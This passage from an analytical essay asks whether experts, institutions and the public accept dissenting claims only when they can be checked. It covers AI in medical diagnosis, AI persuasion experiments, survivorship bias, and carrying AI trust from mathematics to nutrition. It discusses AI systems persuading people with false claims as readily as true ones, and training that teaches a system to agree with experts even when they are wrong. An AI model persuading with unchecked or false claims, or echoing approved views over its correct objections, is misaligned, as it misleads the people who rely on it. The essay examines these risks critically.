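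Even in the maze, checking the highlighted path can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it. If the path runs through a wall, the AI's explanation is wrong, but another path may still exist. Fok and Weld also expect one path to be of little use when the question is which of three exits is nearest. People would need to see the shortest path to each exit, much as a patient comparing two treatments would need to see the outcome of both.

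When people can't verify advice, they often misjudge how much weight to give it. In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues published an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but access to its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated its predictions as independent of their own assessments, although both were based on the same X-ray.

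Ethan Goh and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with 50 doctors and GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Doctors who could use GPT-4 gained little from it. Their median score on difficult diagnostic cases was 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it.

Later studies found larger gains, though not because doctors had learned to tell good advice from bad:

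- In 2025 Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.
- Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) used a system that gave its own diagnosis and then listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. Doctors scored 85% if they saw its opinion first and 82% if they saw it second, compared with 75% without it.
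- Also in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues put deliberate errors into the AI's advice for half of the cases that some doctors saw. All of the doctors had been trained to use AI, but the faulty advice reduced their accuracy by 14 points.

Qazi's result counts against the general claim, since those doctors followed wrong advice that no check had confirmed. It doesn't refute the claim, because accepting an AI's diagnosis for one patient doesn't require a doctor to give up a belief that the whole profession shares. In Agweyu and colleagues' 2026 Kenyan trial in everyday practice, reviewers preferred the treatment plans of clinicians who had AI Consult. This suggests that those clinicians also often took an AI's advice, although they couldn't know at the time whether their patients would do better.

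The public may have trouble using even good advice. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. AI models from 2024 identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full description. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some of the people using the models left out important details, and some didn't use a correct suggestion.

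### Acceptance without a check

People also accept claims because somebody argues well for them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and human persuaders try to change people's minds about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems moved ratings about 14 points further, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8 points further. Of the people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

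The AI systems apparently won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. How strongly people felt that a persuader had made things up barely correlated with the share of its claims that were false.

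This seems to conflict with the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, in which good arguments led people to the right answer. But those people could work out for themselves whether the argument was correct, whereas someone who reads 37 claims about immigration or taxes in 14 minutes can't look them all up. If true and false claims are equally persuasive, being persuaded is no evidence that a claim is true, and a reader who gave it a 5% chance of being true beforehand should still give it 5%.

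When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But people can act before the effect fades. In another experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7. The participants were members of the public, so the results don't show that an AI could talk nutrition researchers out of a long-held belief.

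Institutions can adopt dissent that has already failed a check. From about 2000, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs that trials had shown to work. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths. Mbeki had found some of the dissenting arguments on the internet. A government that consulted an AI system could make the same mistake if the system argued well for a false claim.

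Trusting a source is often more reasonable than checking its claim. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, they should accept the AI's, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Mathematicians also rely on one another, as Gowers did when he left the number theory in the unit distance disproof to colleagues who knew the subject.

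So the claim that only checkable dissent gets accepted is false for institutions and the public. It is roughly right for experts, if we count checks by trusted colleagues and a good record on similar questions. Even this conclusion about experts rests largely on well-known cases, which may be a biased sample.

### Why the known cases mislead

Historians remember Semmelweis, Wegener and Marshall because later evidence showed they were right. A doctor who was right about something nobody has been able to test would still look like a crank or be unknown.

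Two fields might each produce 1,000 dissenting claims, 50 of them true, with claims easy to check in one field and hard to check in the other. If researchers eventually confirm all 50 true claims in the easy field but only one in the hard field, a historian will count 51 dissenters who turned out to be right. Fifty of them, or 98%, will come from the easy field, even though both fields produced the same number of true claims. The historian might conclude that dissenters in the hard field are nearly always wrong.

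Any study of which true dissent gets accepted has the same problem, because nobody can identify the true claims that were never confirmed. We also might not know whether an untested claim was true if nutrition researchers adopted it because a respected colleague believed it.

A fairer study would start with dissenting claims as people made them, including those that turned out to be wrong. Before anyone knew the result, researchers would rate how easily each claim could be checked. They would then record which claims experts accepted and when. This wouldn't show how many of the unconfirmed claims were true, but it would show whether experts accept claims that nobody has checked. AI systems make such a study easier, since developers could log every answer that contradicts a published guideline or survey of experts.

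### True claims that get lost

If experts wait for a check, they will miss some true claims, especially in fields like nutrition. If the only available check has a 30% false-accept rate, a claim that passes it is only 14% likely to be true, as the first table showed. A cautious expert would reject all such claims, including the true ones.

It may be a mistake to ignore all of these claims, even if it is sensible to reject each one, because a claim that is probably false can still be worth testing. If a trial costs $100 million and a true claim would be worth $10 billion in longer lives, a 5% chance that the claim is true makes the trial worth up to $500 million, as long as it gives a reliable answer and people act on it. The trial is worth much less if it is likely to be inconclusive, as the Women's Health Initiative was on breast cancer.

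People can also act on some claims without believing them. Someone told that giving up dairy would help them live longer might decide they have little to lose by trying it, but a central bank can't experiment as freely with interest rates.

AI developers could make the losses harder to notice. If they train a system on nutrition by rewarding answers that experts approve of, the system will learn to agree with the experts even where they are wrong. The training would then remove the system's correct objections before anyone could reject them.

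### From mathematics to nutrition

An AI system that has refuted a famous conjecture has shown that it can sometimes find things that experts have missed. But much of its record in mathematics may be due to the checks, so that record may be a weaker reason to give it a hearing when it contradicts nutrition researchers.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 counterexamples to various conjectures, and 990 of them are wrong. A computer tests them all in an hour, and the developers announce only the ten that work, so to the public the system has been right ten times out of ten. If it makes 1,000 claims about diet with the same accuracy, 990 will be wrong, but no computer can test the claims and filter those out. Rybin's conversation with GPT-5.6 Pro was a mild case of this filtering, since the model reported testing thousands of networks that failed before it found one that worked.

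Anyone who wants to extend their trust in a system from mathematics to nutrition needs to know how often it is right before anyone checks its answers, and needs a reason to think that its skill transfers. Developers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding proofs that pass a check, but there is no equally good signal for long-term diet claims. Even a perfect reasoner would be limited by the data. If the existing studies don't contain enough deaths to distinguish a 10% benefit from none, better reasoning won't settle the question, and the system would have to recognise this and say that it doesn't know.

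The best evidence would be a track record in nutrition itself. Before a set of diet trials reported their results, researchers could ask both the system and a panel of experts to predict them, and score only the trials on which they disagreed. If the system was right in 30 of 40 disagreements, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since coin tosses would do that well only about once in 900 attempts. The researchers would have to record the system's predictions in advance and count all of them, or the developers could again publish only the successes.

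Such a record would justify taking the system's next prediction about a similar trial seriously, even if most experts disagreed. But most short diet trials measure things like weight, blood pressure or cholesterol over a few months. A system could predict these well and still be wrong about who lives longer, as the cardiologists were when they judged heart drugs by their effect on extra heartbeats.
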